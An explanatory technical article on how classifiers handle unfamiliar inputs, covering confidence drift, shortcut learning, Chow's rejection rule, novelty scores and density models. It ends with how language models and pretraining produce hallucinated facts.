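Multiplying the input of a ReLU network by ever larger numbers makes its logits grow, and a search for fooling images selects pictures that produce a large gap between logits. Rotating, blurring or redrawing a picture keeps its pixel values within the usual range, but often moves the features away from the directions the later layers respond to, which lowers the confidence. The label is still "cat" in all three rows, so even a classifier that has almost reached its default doesn't abstain.

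Hein and colleagues observed both effects in one network trained on CIFAR-10:

| Inputs | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | – |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.856 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.035 |

Confidence was lower on house numbers and new kinds of object than on familiar photographs, as Kang and colleagues would predict. But it moved only part of the way towards the default, which is 0.10 for ten equally common classes. An average of 0.764 is still much closer to certainty.

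By contrast, the AUROC for the altered noise was 0.035, which means that the network was almost always more confident about this noise than about a real photograph. Even the result for unaltered noise is weak evidence of how the network would respond to an aeroplane. Bisgin and colleagues object to testing with noise because it gives no insight into how a method responds to objects from unlisted classes.

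Rocha and colleagues attribute the conflict to the type of network. They limit their claim of unlimited growth to regression networks without normalisation. Normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network. They also point out that softmax shares can't exceed 1. That limit can explain why a classifier's outputs stay bounded, but not why they return to the default, since a share can still approach 1. Kang and colleagues also found similar drift in networks with and without normalisation.

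Rocha and colleagues' sigmoid network for x² levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The best constant answer over the training range is 3, the average of x². A bounded output can therefore settle far from this default, at least when the input is a single number.

### Missing familiar features

Unfamiliar objects often get low logits. According to the familiarity hypothesis, this is mainly because they lack the features of the listed classes, not because the network detects something new in them. For example, an aeroplane might have the smooth metal of a truck but no large wheels or cargo area, so it would activate fewer of the features that raise the "truck" logit.

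In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, photographs from those six classes activated about ten features above a chosen threshold, while photographs from the other four activated about six features. Another network was trained on eight kinds of object. When it was shown other kinds of object, most of the differences between its highest logits came from features that support one of the eight classes and weaken when the object is blurred.

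If the hypothesis is right, low logits are an unreliable sign of novelty. A dog half hidden behind a fence can get low logits because the fence hides its familiar features. A picture of a dog beside an aeroplane can get a high "dog" logit because all the dog's usual features are still visible.

An unlisted object that shares most of its features with a listed class can also get a high logit. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". The digit network that Hein and colleagues trained fits this pattern, with an average confidence of 0.99 on digits, 0.82 on a collection that includes handwritten letters, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.49 on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Handwritten letters share strokes and curves with digits, so they contain more features the network has learned than the photographs do.

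### What a wrong answer can reveal

The label for a single unfamiliar picture reveals little about what a network has learned. If the network labels an aeroplane "truck", that doesn't show that it detected a resemblance to trucks, because it had to choose one of its fixed labels. If the feature values are small, the answer may be the most common label in the training set.

A classifier's confidence isn't enough to show whether an input is unfamiliar. It can be 99% for a fooling image that doesn't resemble the object in its label, and low for a familiar object, such as a dog, that is half hidden. Researchers can learn much more from a regular pattern of errors across many pictures, particularly when they change one property at a time.

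Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger. A network could therefore solve the task by shape, by size or by location, and a test set made in the same way couldn't show which rule it had learned. Pictures that break the usual combinations can:

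| Test picture | Answer by shape | Answer by size | Answer by location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large star, top right | Star | Star | Star |
| Small star, top right | Star | Moon | Star |
| Large star, top left | Star | Star | Moon |

The network did well on pictures like those in training but no better than chance when location stopped being a reliable clue, so it had learned the location rule. Geirhos and colleagues call this a shortcut, a rule that works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data from a different one. They stress that the network could not have learned from the training pictures that people wanted it to use shape.

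Networks also rely on shortcuts in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but fail when the cow is on a beach. This error could come from the missing grass or from the presence of sand. Another network described green hills without any animals as a herd of grazing sheep, so in that case the background was enough to produce the answer.

They also show a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, which standard networks label as an elephant. The forced choice is less of a problem here than with the aeroplane, because the networks could have answered with a kind of cat. The error is therefore good evidence that texture outweighs shape, at least when the two conflict.

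The same method works when every available answer is wrong, as when a classifier with no "aeroplane" label is shown an aeroplane. A researcher could paste many different aeroplanes onto a runway, a lawn and a plain grey background. If the answers were usually "truck" on the runway and "dog" on the lawn, the background must affect the answer. If they stayed the same on all three backgrounds, the researcher could change the aeroplane's colour or hide its wheels instead.

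Fooling images can be informative for the same reason. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that a pattern labelled "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and that one labelled "baseball" had red stitching on white. In many patterns that repeated an element, removing some copies slightly lowered the network's confidence. They concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of an object.

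Some of these features are common to several networks. When Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights, about 64% of the fooling images made for one got the same label from the other. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture, the figure was about 17% to 21%. If 1,000 labels were equally likely, the networks would agree by chance on 0.1% of images. But only about 6% of the images got the same label from both copies of AlexNet with at least 99% confidence from each. Many of the images therefore also depended on features peculiar to one network.

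A pattern of errors can have several explanations, and choosing between them may require other evidence. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but much less well in those from new hospitals. Different equipment or different patients could have caused the drop. But researchers found that the network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible in the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could predict it fairly well from the hospital alone.

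## Ways of letting a classifier reject an input

A classifier that can abstain needs a rule for when to do so. The best-known rule comes from C. K. Chow, who studied character-reading machines in the 1950s, and it takes its name from his 1970 paper. The rule compares the classifier's expected gain from answering with its gain from abstaining.

### Chow's rule

In the game that Kang and colleagues used, a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong label loses 4, and abstaining earns nothing. If p is the probability that a label is correct, choosing it earns on average

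p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4

Suppose a classifier gains 1 point for a correct label, loses 4 for a wrong one and scores 0 for abstaining. If its most likely label has probability p, giving that label scores p − 4(1 − p) points on average, so the classifier should answer only when p is above 0.8. If a blurred animal is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, either label would lose 1.5 points on average, so abstaining is better. If the chance of a dog is 90%, answering "dog" gains 0.5 points on average.

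The threshold depends on the stakes. If a wrong label lost 99 points, the threshold would be 0.99.

Researchers usually write the rule with a penalty of 0 for a correct label, 1 for a wrong one and c for abstaining. The average penalty for answering is then 1 − p. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) gives the resulting rule for any number of classes, which is to reject an input if its largest probability is below 1 − c. In the game, a player scores 5 points less for a wrong label than for a correct one, and 1 point less for abstaining, so c is 1/5 and the threshold is again 0.8.

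To follow this rule, the classifier doesn't need exact probabilities, only estimates that fall on the correct side of the threshold. With c = 0.2, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, because both exceed the threshold of 0.8. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, and that Fumera and colleagues found the rule did poorly when the estimates contained large errors.

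### Ambiguous inputs and new ones

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. Ambiguity rejection applies when the correct label is unclear, as with the blurred animal. Novelty rejection applies when the input lies in a region with little or no training data.

Applying Chow's rule to the softmax output handles ambiguous inputs, but it can fail badly on unfamiliar ones. Suppose an aeroplane gets a share of 0.95 for "truck". Under the rule, the classifier answers "truck" because the expected gain is 0.75 points, but the answer is wrong and loses 4 points.

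The 0.95 is the probability of "truck" assuming the picture shows one of the listed classes. If q is the probability that it does, which the softmax doesn't estimate, the chance that "truck" is correct is 0.95 × q. Answering is better than rejecting only if this product exceeds 0.8, so q must be above 0.84.

A system that rejects new classes therefore needs a second number, a score for whether the input belongs to any of the listed classes. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines the task as returning this score along with the class probabilities. Most such scores are not probabilities, so developers can't use them as q in Chow's rule. They usually choose a threshold instead, for example one that accepts 95% of familiar pictures.

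### Scores from a trained classifier

The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It works to some extent because a classifier's outputs often move towards a low-confidence default on unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as highly competitive. But Chow's rule uses the same number to detect ambiguity, so the score can't distinguish a blurred dog from a new object.

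The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the level of the logits that the softmax discards. With the sign reversed so that a higher value means a more familiar input, it is

s(x) = log Σ exp(zₖ)

For the logits 2, 1 and 0.1, the exponentials add up to 11.212, and the score is 2.42. Subtracting 10 from every logit leaves the softmax shares unchanged but lowers the score to −7.58. With a threshold of 0, the classifier would accept an input with the first set of logits and reject one with the second.

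Vaze and colleagues recommend a similar score, the largest logit, which is 2 in the first case and −8 in the second. The energy score is always higher than the largest logit, by at most log K, which is 1.10 with three classes. Both scores depend on the overall level of the logits, which the cross-entropy loss doesn't control.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead of the logits. Lee and colleagues introduced this method in 2018. A program computes the centre μ_c of each class's training features and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around those centres. The score for an input with features h is

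s(x) = −min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The inverse of Σ gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A picture that differs from the nearest centre by 2 in only the first feature has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1, while the same difference in only the second gives (2/0.5)² = 16, so the picture looks much less familiar.

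This score can reject inputs that a classifier labels confidently. The logits in the clustering example left out the squared term, but a distance includes it, so the new point at 100 would count as very unfamiliar.

OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's replacement for the softmax, adds an "unknown" output without training on any unknown pictures. According to Vaze and colleagues, it was the first deep learning method for this task. For each class, OpenMax stores the average logits of the correctly classified training pictures. It fits a curve to the largest distances from that average using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. For a new picture, OpenMax uses the curve to estimate the probability that the picture is too far from the class's average to belong to the class. It moves that fraction of the class's logit to "unknown".

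Suppose an aeroplane has logits of 4 for "truck", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", so the softmax gives "truck" 0.94. If the curve for trucks returns 0.75, OpenMax moves 3 of the 4 points, leaving 1 for "truck" and giving 3 to "unknown". A softmax over the four outputs then gives "unknown" 0.76 and "truck" 0.10. (The full method adjusts several of the highest logits, with smaller corrections for lower ranks.)

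### Training with pictures of other things

Developers can also show the network unlisted objects during training. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a large and diverse extra collection as a stand-in for unfamiliar inputs, as *AP-OOD* (2026) describes it. For these extra pictures, the target is an even split between the classes. The total loss is

L = average of −log p_c over familiar pictures + α × average of −(1/K) Σ log pₖ over outliers

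The number α determines how much the outliers count. An even split as the target gives a softmax classifier a gradient to learn from, whereas an all-zero target would give none. For an aeroplane with shares of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, the gradient with respect to the logits is pₖ − 1/3, or (0.33, −0.09, −0.23). Training therefore lowers the "cat" logit and raises the other two until the shares are equal. The largest share can then serve as the rejection score.

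Adding a "none of these" class is more direct than outlier exposure. The last layer gets another set of weights, and the target for each outlier is 1 for "none of these" and 0 for every other class. The network can then give an unfamiliar picture a high probability of being "none of these", whereas outlier exposure can only train it to spread probability across the listed classes. Both methods depend on the training outliers resembling the unfamiliar pictures the system receives later.

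### Accuracy and rejection

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on their listed classes were also better at detecting inputs from other classes. They trained small networks on some of the classes in standard collections, such as six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and used the remaining classes as unfamiliar inputs. They tested the largest softmax share and two versions of ARPL, a more complicated method that compares features with learned points representing everything outside a class. Across methods and collections, the correlation between accuracy on the listed classes and AUROC for the unlisted ones was 0.95.

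Differences between the collections may explain part of this correlation. Handwritten digits, for instance, are easy both to classify and to tell apart from digits left out of training. A larger test partly avoids this problem because all its networks classified the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. Vaze and colleagues chose two sets of 1,000 other categories as unfamiliar inputs. One set was harder because its categories were closer in meaning to the ImageNet classes. The correlation was 0.88 for the hard set and 0.63 for the easy one. Among five ResNets of different sizes, it was at least 0.99 for both sets.

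Vaze and colleagues then improved the baseline with longer training, more varied image alterations, and label smoothing. With the largest logit as the score, it set new records on four of six benchmarks. When the best earlier method was given the same training improvements, the two performed almost equally well.

They explain the correlation by calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of its answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. They argue that more accurate networks should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a more reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. But calibration only concerns pictures of the listed classes. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on cats, dogs and trucks and still label every aeroplane "truck" with a confidence of 0.99.

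Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, found that detection of unfamiliar inputs improves with accuracy only up to a point. They took 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in their ImageNet training, and tested each with 21 detectors on eight collections of unfamiliar pictures. Detection improved with accuracy up to the ordinary network's 76.19% (rank correlation 0.38), but above that the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Many of the less accurate networks had trained on adversarially altered pictures, so the initial rise may partly reflect that kind of training. The later decline is small, but it shows that better accuracy doesn't automatically bring better rejection.

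Krumpl and colleagues also tested how well three scores separate a network's correct answers from its errors on familiar pictures, which is the task Chow's rule addresses. The scores were the largest softmax share, a nearest-neighbour distance between features, and GRAM, which uses statistics of the features from many layers. The table gives typical AUROCs.

| Score | Correct answers vs errors | Correctly labelled familiar pictures vs unfamiliar ones | Mislabelled familiar pictures vs unfamiliar ones |
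|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM detects unfamiliar pictures well but detects errors no better than chance. The softmax share is the best of the three at detecting errors, but it often fails to distinguish difficult familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. A system that has to handle both ambiguity and novelty may therefore need two scores.

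The best detector also depends on the network. In Krumpl and colleagues' analysis, the combination of training method and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did separately. Several detectors performed best on the ordinary ResNet-50, which researchers had probably used to develop them.

### Results on current benchmarks

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on recent ImageNet classifiers. For some of the 15 collections, the table gives the lowest FPR@95 any detector achieved with EVA02-L, the most accurate of these classifiers.

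| Unfamiliar pictures | Number of pictures | Lowest FPR@95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 10,000 | 1.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 5.8 |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8 |
| Textures | 5,640 | 21.2 |
| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0 |

On most of the older collections, the best detector rejected well over half of the unfamiliar pictures while accepting 95% of the familiar ones. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best detector for each collection after seeing the results. Seven detectors came first on at least one collection, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to use. But some older collections mistakenly include pictures of listed classes, which makes a detector look worse than it is.

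The new collection, Fi-ImageNet-1k, consists of 655 mislabelled pictures from ImageNet's validation set, the labelled pictures that researchers usually use to measure accuracy. Annotators later agreed that each one showed something outside the 1,000 classes. For example, a picture labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. These pictures are harder than a typical unfamiliar photograph because they had already misled people. All eight classifiers had an FPR@95 of at least 64.4% on them with every detector.

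### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that such failures are inevitable when a detector relies on a classifier trained only on the listed classes. Scores from features measure whether an input's features are far from those in training, while scores from logits measure whether no listed label clearly outscores the others. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

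They demonstrated the problem with features by training a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network reached 95% accuracy, but when they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network did not need to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, because cats were the only furry things in its training data. Neural collapse would not help, since it draws the cats' features together without keeping the dogs' features away from them.

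To find out how often a network's features lack the information needed to detect unfamiliar pictures, Li and colleagues ran an oracle test on four ImageNet networks. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar pictures from those of one particular unfamiliar collection, then tested it on new pictures from both. This oracle had a large advantage, because a real detector never sees the unfamiliar collection in advance, but it still couldn't clearly separate familiar pictures from difficult collections such as ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, as irreducible for any detector that uses those features.

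That claim is slightly too strong, because the oracle is linear. A classifier with a hidden layer might separate features that a linear one can't, as happened with van den Oord and colleagues' speech features. So the oracle's error is a useful estimate of the missing information, but it isn't a strict limit.

Often the features contain the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but the detector doesn't isolate it. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and chose the number that worked best for each unfamiliar collection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose the right ones without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

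A result from Rozumnyi and colleagues supports this explanation. They used SigLIP 2, a network that compares pictures with names written as text, and scored each picture by how much better it matched the ImageNet names than a list of other names. When a language model supplied names of similar things for that list, FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 51.3%. With the true names of the unlisted objects, it fell to 6.0%. The network's features could therefore distinguish nearly all of these objects from the listed classes when it was given the objects' true names.

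Rejecting inputs by their logits can also fail because a familiar picture can be ambiguous and an unfamiliar one can get a confident label. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several listed classes. When Li and colleagues used logit-based scores to separate such pictures from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Conversely, ImageNet networks were about as confident on pictures of striped textures as on familiar photographs.

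Li and colleagues also measured FPR@95 for 14 ImageNet networks on three unfamiliar collections. It averaged 66.5% for the largest softmax share and over 60% for the largest logit, the energy score and the entropy (how evenly the softmax divides its total). The table gives percentages for three of the networks.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, softmax share | ImageNet-OOD, energy | Textures, softmax share | Textures, energy |
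|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 66.2 | 59.4 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6 | 66.3 | 55.1 | 44.0 |
| DINOv2, largest version | 56.2 | 46.9 | 48.0 | 38.9 |

These figures are much worse than the 18.8% and 21.2% that Rozumnyi and colleagues report for the same two collections. One reason is that Li and colleagues tested only four scores here, all computed from the logits. Another is that EVA02-L had been trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures, so its encoder may have already learned the unlisted classes. Li and colleagues also found that detection on ImageNet-OOD improved sharply in networks trained on ImageNet-21k.

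A language test used a BART model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, FPR@95 was 95% to 96%, while a random score would give 95%. This is weaker evidence than the picture tests because SNLI uses the same three labels, so most users would want the model to accept these pairs if it labels them correctly.

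### Whether the usual remedies help

Outlier exposure improved rejection but lowered accuracy. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with additional outlier pictures. The second detected new classes better in most of the six test collections, though not in handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. But its accuracy on familiar classes was more than 10% lower when the pictures were damaged or came from other sources. Training the network to be unsure about a wide range of pictures had apparently also made it unsure about unusual pictures of familiar classes, such as a dog at night.

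The "none" class worked only for objects similar to its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none". The network put new pictures of bottles and cans in the "none" class, but it didn't reliably do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. This is a harsh test, because two kinds of object are a very small sample of everything else. A larger collection of examples would cover more cases, but developers would still have to anticipate what the system will encounter.

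Combining scores from features and logits helped on textures but not consistently elsewhere. Li and colleagues also object to methods that rely on disagreement between several plausible versions of a network. With more training data, fewer versions remain plausible, so the disagreement shrinks even though new classes still exist. They confirmed this with a last layer trained on fixed features for three classes. Their argument may apply less well to whole networks, because networks that agree on every training picture could still disagree about an unfamiliar object, such as an aeroplane.

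Detection of unfamiliar inputs improves slowly as networks get larger and are trained on more data. Even with the largest of 12 networks, a version of DINOv2 trained on pictures from the web, the linear oracle had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best practical detector was consistently worse than the oracle. In a wider comparison of 54 networks, detection improved almost linearly with accuracy when accuracy was low or medium, much as Vaze and colleagues had found. Above about 75% accuracy, the results varied more, and the choice of training data mattered more.

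Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to Li and colleagues and calls the two sets of findings complementary. The work began with a document classifier whose detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, far below chance. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, although both the classifier and the detector had been trained on them. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the same detector scored 0.911, so some apparent failures of detection are faults in the test.

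In 19 settings without this fault, however, a classifier trained with examples of the unfamiliar class reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector trained without such examples matched it. This agrees with Li and colleagues' oracle test. Some gap is unavoidable because the oracle is trained on the class it has to detect, so the size of the gap mainly measures how much those examples help.

### Density models

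A generative model that assigns a probability density p(x) to each picture seems better suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a developer could reject pictures with a low density.

This can fail badly. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to SVHN's images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) studied normalizing flows, models that transform data into simple noise through reversible steps. They attributed the failure to these models' design, which leads them to learn how neighbouring pixels relate instead of what a picture shows. Images of house numbers have smooth, predictable pixels, so they can get a high density even though the model wasn't trained on any.

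Li and colleagues found similar behaviour in a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. It did reasonably well at detecting that pictures of plants and animals from iNaturalist were unfamiliar, but failed on textures. When they added noise to pictures of textures, the model often reconstructed them accurately, although it had never trained on them. Like an autoencoder that has learned to draw edges and surfaces in any arrangement, it could reconstruct a picture well even when the subject was unfamiliar.

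They also argue that even a perfect density model answers a different question. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is new are

odds(new) = [π / (1 − π)] × p(x | new) / p(x | familiar)

where π is the share of new inputs. A density model estimates only the denominator of the second fraction. In Li and colleagues' example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The points −3 and 3 have the same density under the familiar curve. But the point 3 is about 55 times as likely under the new curve as under the familiar one, while −3 is about 3,000 times less likely.

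The correct density model gives an AUROC of about 0.86 in this example. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of all the data, gives 0.92, because it treats points as less familiar the further right they lie. But it succeeds only because the new inputs lie on the right. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 0.08, while the correct model's would still be 0.86. The example proves that density isn't the best score when the developer knows what the new inputs will look like, but it doesn't provide a better one for a developer who doesn't know.

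Ranking inputs by density amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. Whether a spread is even depends on how the data represents a picture. Changing the coordinates can change which of two pictures has the higher density, but it doesn't change the ratio in Bayes' rule.

A very high density can also be unusual. If 100 numbers each follow a standard bell curve, the point where all of them are 0 has the highest density, about e⁵⁰ times that of a typical point. But almost no sample comes close to it, because the squares of the 100 numbers nearly always add up to roughly 100. Some researchers therefore test whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. Li and colleagues reply that the result depends on the property checked. The all-zero point has a very unusual length but an ordinary average, since most samples also average close to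 0.

A density model can also be too detailed for the user's purpose. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 equally common dog breeds and 10 equally common cat breeds. If cats and dogs are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breeds would score every dog as more unusual than every cat. A model that ignores breeds would be better for a developer who wants to detect aeroplanes.

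### When detection is learnable

Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that learning novelty detection from familiar examples alone can be impossible, even under fairly strict conditions. If familiar and new inputs can be identical, no rule can separate them perfectly. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that preventing this overlap isn't enough. Any finite set of training examples is compatible with infinitely many regions of familiar inputs, and an algorithm cannot determine where the true one ends.

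Further assumptions can make the task possible. Suppose the developer knows that every new input is more than 3 units away from every familiar one. With training points at 1, 2, 10 and 11, the algorithm can accept anything from −2 to 5 and from 7 to 14, because no new input can lie within 3 units of a familiar one. It rejects everything else, such as 6 and 100. It never accepts a new input, and with more training examples it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones.

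Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish non-uniform from uniform learning. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm eventually reaches the desired accuracy, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need. In uniform learning, the same number of examples is enough for every case the assumptions allow. The table gives their main results.

| Assumption about the inputs | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
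|---|---|---|
| Familiar and new inputs don't overlap | Not always possible | Not always possible |
| A gap of known minimum size separates them | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes gradually | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (without holes or dents) | Not always possible in two or more dimensions | Not always possible in two or more dimensions |
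| No overlap, a convex familiar region, and familiar inputs with a density | Possible | Not always possible, even with a known maximum size |

These results are more hopeful than Fang and colleagues' and may help explain why detectors often work on benchmarks, where the new inputs can be clearly different from familiar ones. But whoever chooses the algorithm has to know that the assumption holds, and training data from the listed classes can't confirm it. The assumption must also hold in whatever space the detector uses. Photographs of cats and dogs don't overlap as pictures, but their features overlapped almost entirely in Li and colleagues' network for classifying aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

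## Language models: a fixed set of tokens, open-ended text

A language model is also a classifier with a fixed list of answers. It reads the text so far and returns one logit for every token in its vocabulary. A program uses these logits to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The model's answers are open-ended because the steps combine. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one step has 100,000 possible outcomes, two steps have 10 billion, and 20 steps have 100,000²⁰, or 10^100. To choose among all these sequences, the model computes only 20 × 100,000 = 2 million logits. A classifier with a separate output for each sequence would need more logits than there are atoms in the observable universe. (The number of different texts is somewhat smaller, because several sequences can spell the same text. "Aeroplane" might be one token, or "aero" followed by "plane".)

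The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

If a model gives "I" a probability of 0.2 at the start of its reply, then gives "don't" 0.5 after "I" and "know" 0.9 after "I don't", a sampled reply begins with "I don't know" 9% of the time. The softmax never returns zero, so a program that samples from the full distribution could in principle produce any sequence up to the maximum length. A program that always takes the most probable token produces one text per prompt, and a narrow last layer may prevent a few tokens from ever being the most probable.

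### How the "unknown word" output disappeared

Many older language models used whole words as tokens. Developers listed perhaps the 10,000 most common words in the training text and replaced all the rest with a single "unknown" token. Such a model couldn't write "Denison", the name of a fish in an earlier example, if it wasn't listed. At best, the model could output "unknown" in that position.

Subword tokens largely solved this problem. In one common method, a program starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens and rare ones as several, so "Denison" might become "Den", "is" and "on". A character missing from the vocabulary, such as a new emoji, would still need an "unknown" token. Byte tokens avoid this because computers store text as bytes, which have only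 256 possible values, and a vocabulary that includes all 256 can represent any text.

The "unknown" output meant that a word was missing from the list, not that the model lacked information. But it let a model predict a rare name without choosing a particular one. A subword model has to spell out some name unless it writes something like "I don't know". That reply is always among its possible outputs, so a missing output can't explain why a language model invents an answer instead of abstaining.

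### Why writing valid text is harder than recognising it

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the DeepSeek-V3 model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

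As part of their explanation, they prove that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, would produce errors even if the text contained none.

The proof compares writing with a classification task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Let V be the set of valid texts, E the set of plausible but wrong ones, and |V| and |E| their sizes. Half of the examples in the task are valid texts from the training distribution, and the other half are random members of E. Any language model can do this task if a program accepts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The error rate of the text the model writes then satisfies

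error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

To find δ, take all the texts above the threshold and compare the total probability the model gives them with their share of the training distribution. The difference is δ. The proof has four steps:

1. The classifier wrongly accepts every error above the threshold. Each of these makes up 1/(2|E|) of the task, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much.
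2. The classifier wrongly rejects every valid text at or below the threshold. If such texts have a share q of the training distribution, they make up q/2 of the task.
3. The model gives texts at or below the threshold a total probability of at least q − δ. The valid ones receive at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and none gets more than 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.
4. Adding the errors from steps 1 and 3 gives the bound.

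Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and people in the text always answer birthday questions with a date. The model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, so its answer is wrong 99.7% of the time. As a classifier, it rejects every date because 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore misclassifies the true date, which makes up half of the task. The two valid replies are the true date and "I don't know", so the bound is 2 × ½ − 2/364 − 0, or 99.5%.

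A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. But it would put all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the training text, so δ would be 1 and the bound would permit an error rate of zero.

Pretraining discourages such a model. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a number s, then rescale all probabilities to add up to one. At s = 1, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to s is the model's total probability for those texts minus their true share, much like the softmax gradient p − y. Unless this difference is zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training pushes δ, the size of the difference, towards zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration.

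Adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't fully stop a language model from inventing birthdays. If half of the replies to birthday questions were "I don't know", a well-fitted model would give that reply to about half of the questions about people who don't appear in the training text and invent a date for the rest.

### Facts that appear only once

How often a pretrained model has to invent a fact depends on how many facts are missing from its training text. Alan Turing's estimate of the chance that the next example will be new is the share of examples in the text that appear exactly once. If a collection mentions Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each, this share is 2/10, so about 20% of further birthday questions should concern someone the collection doesn't mention.

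Kalai and colleagues turn this estimate into a bound for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Let s be the share of N training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, and |E| the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

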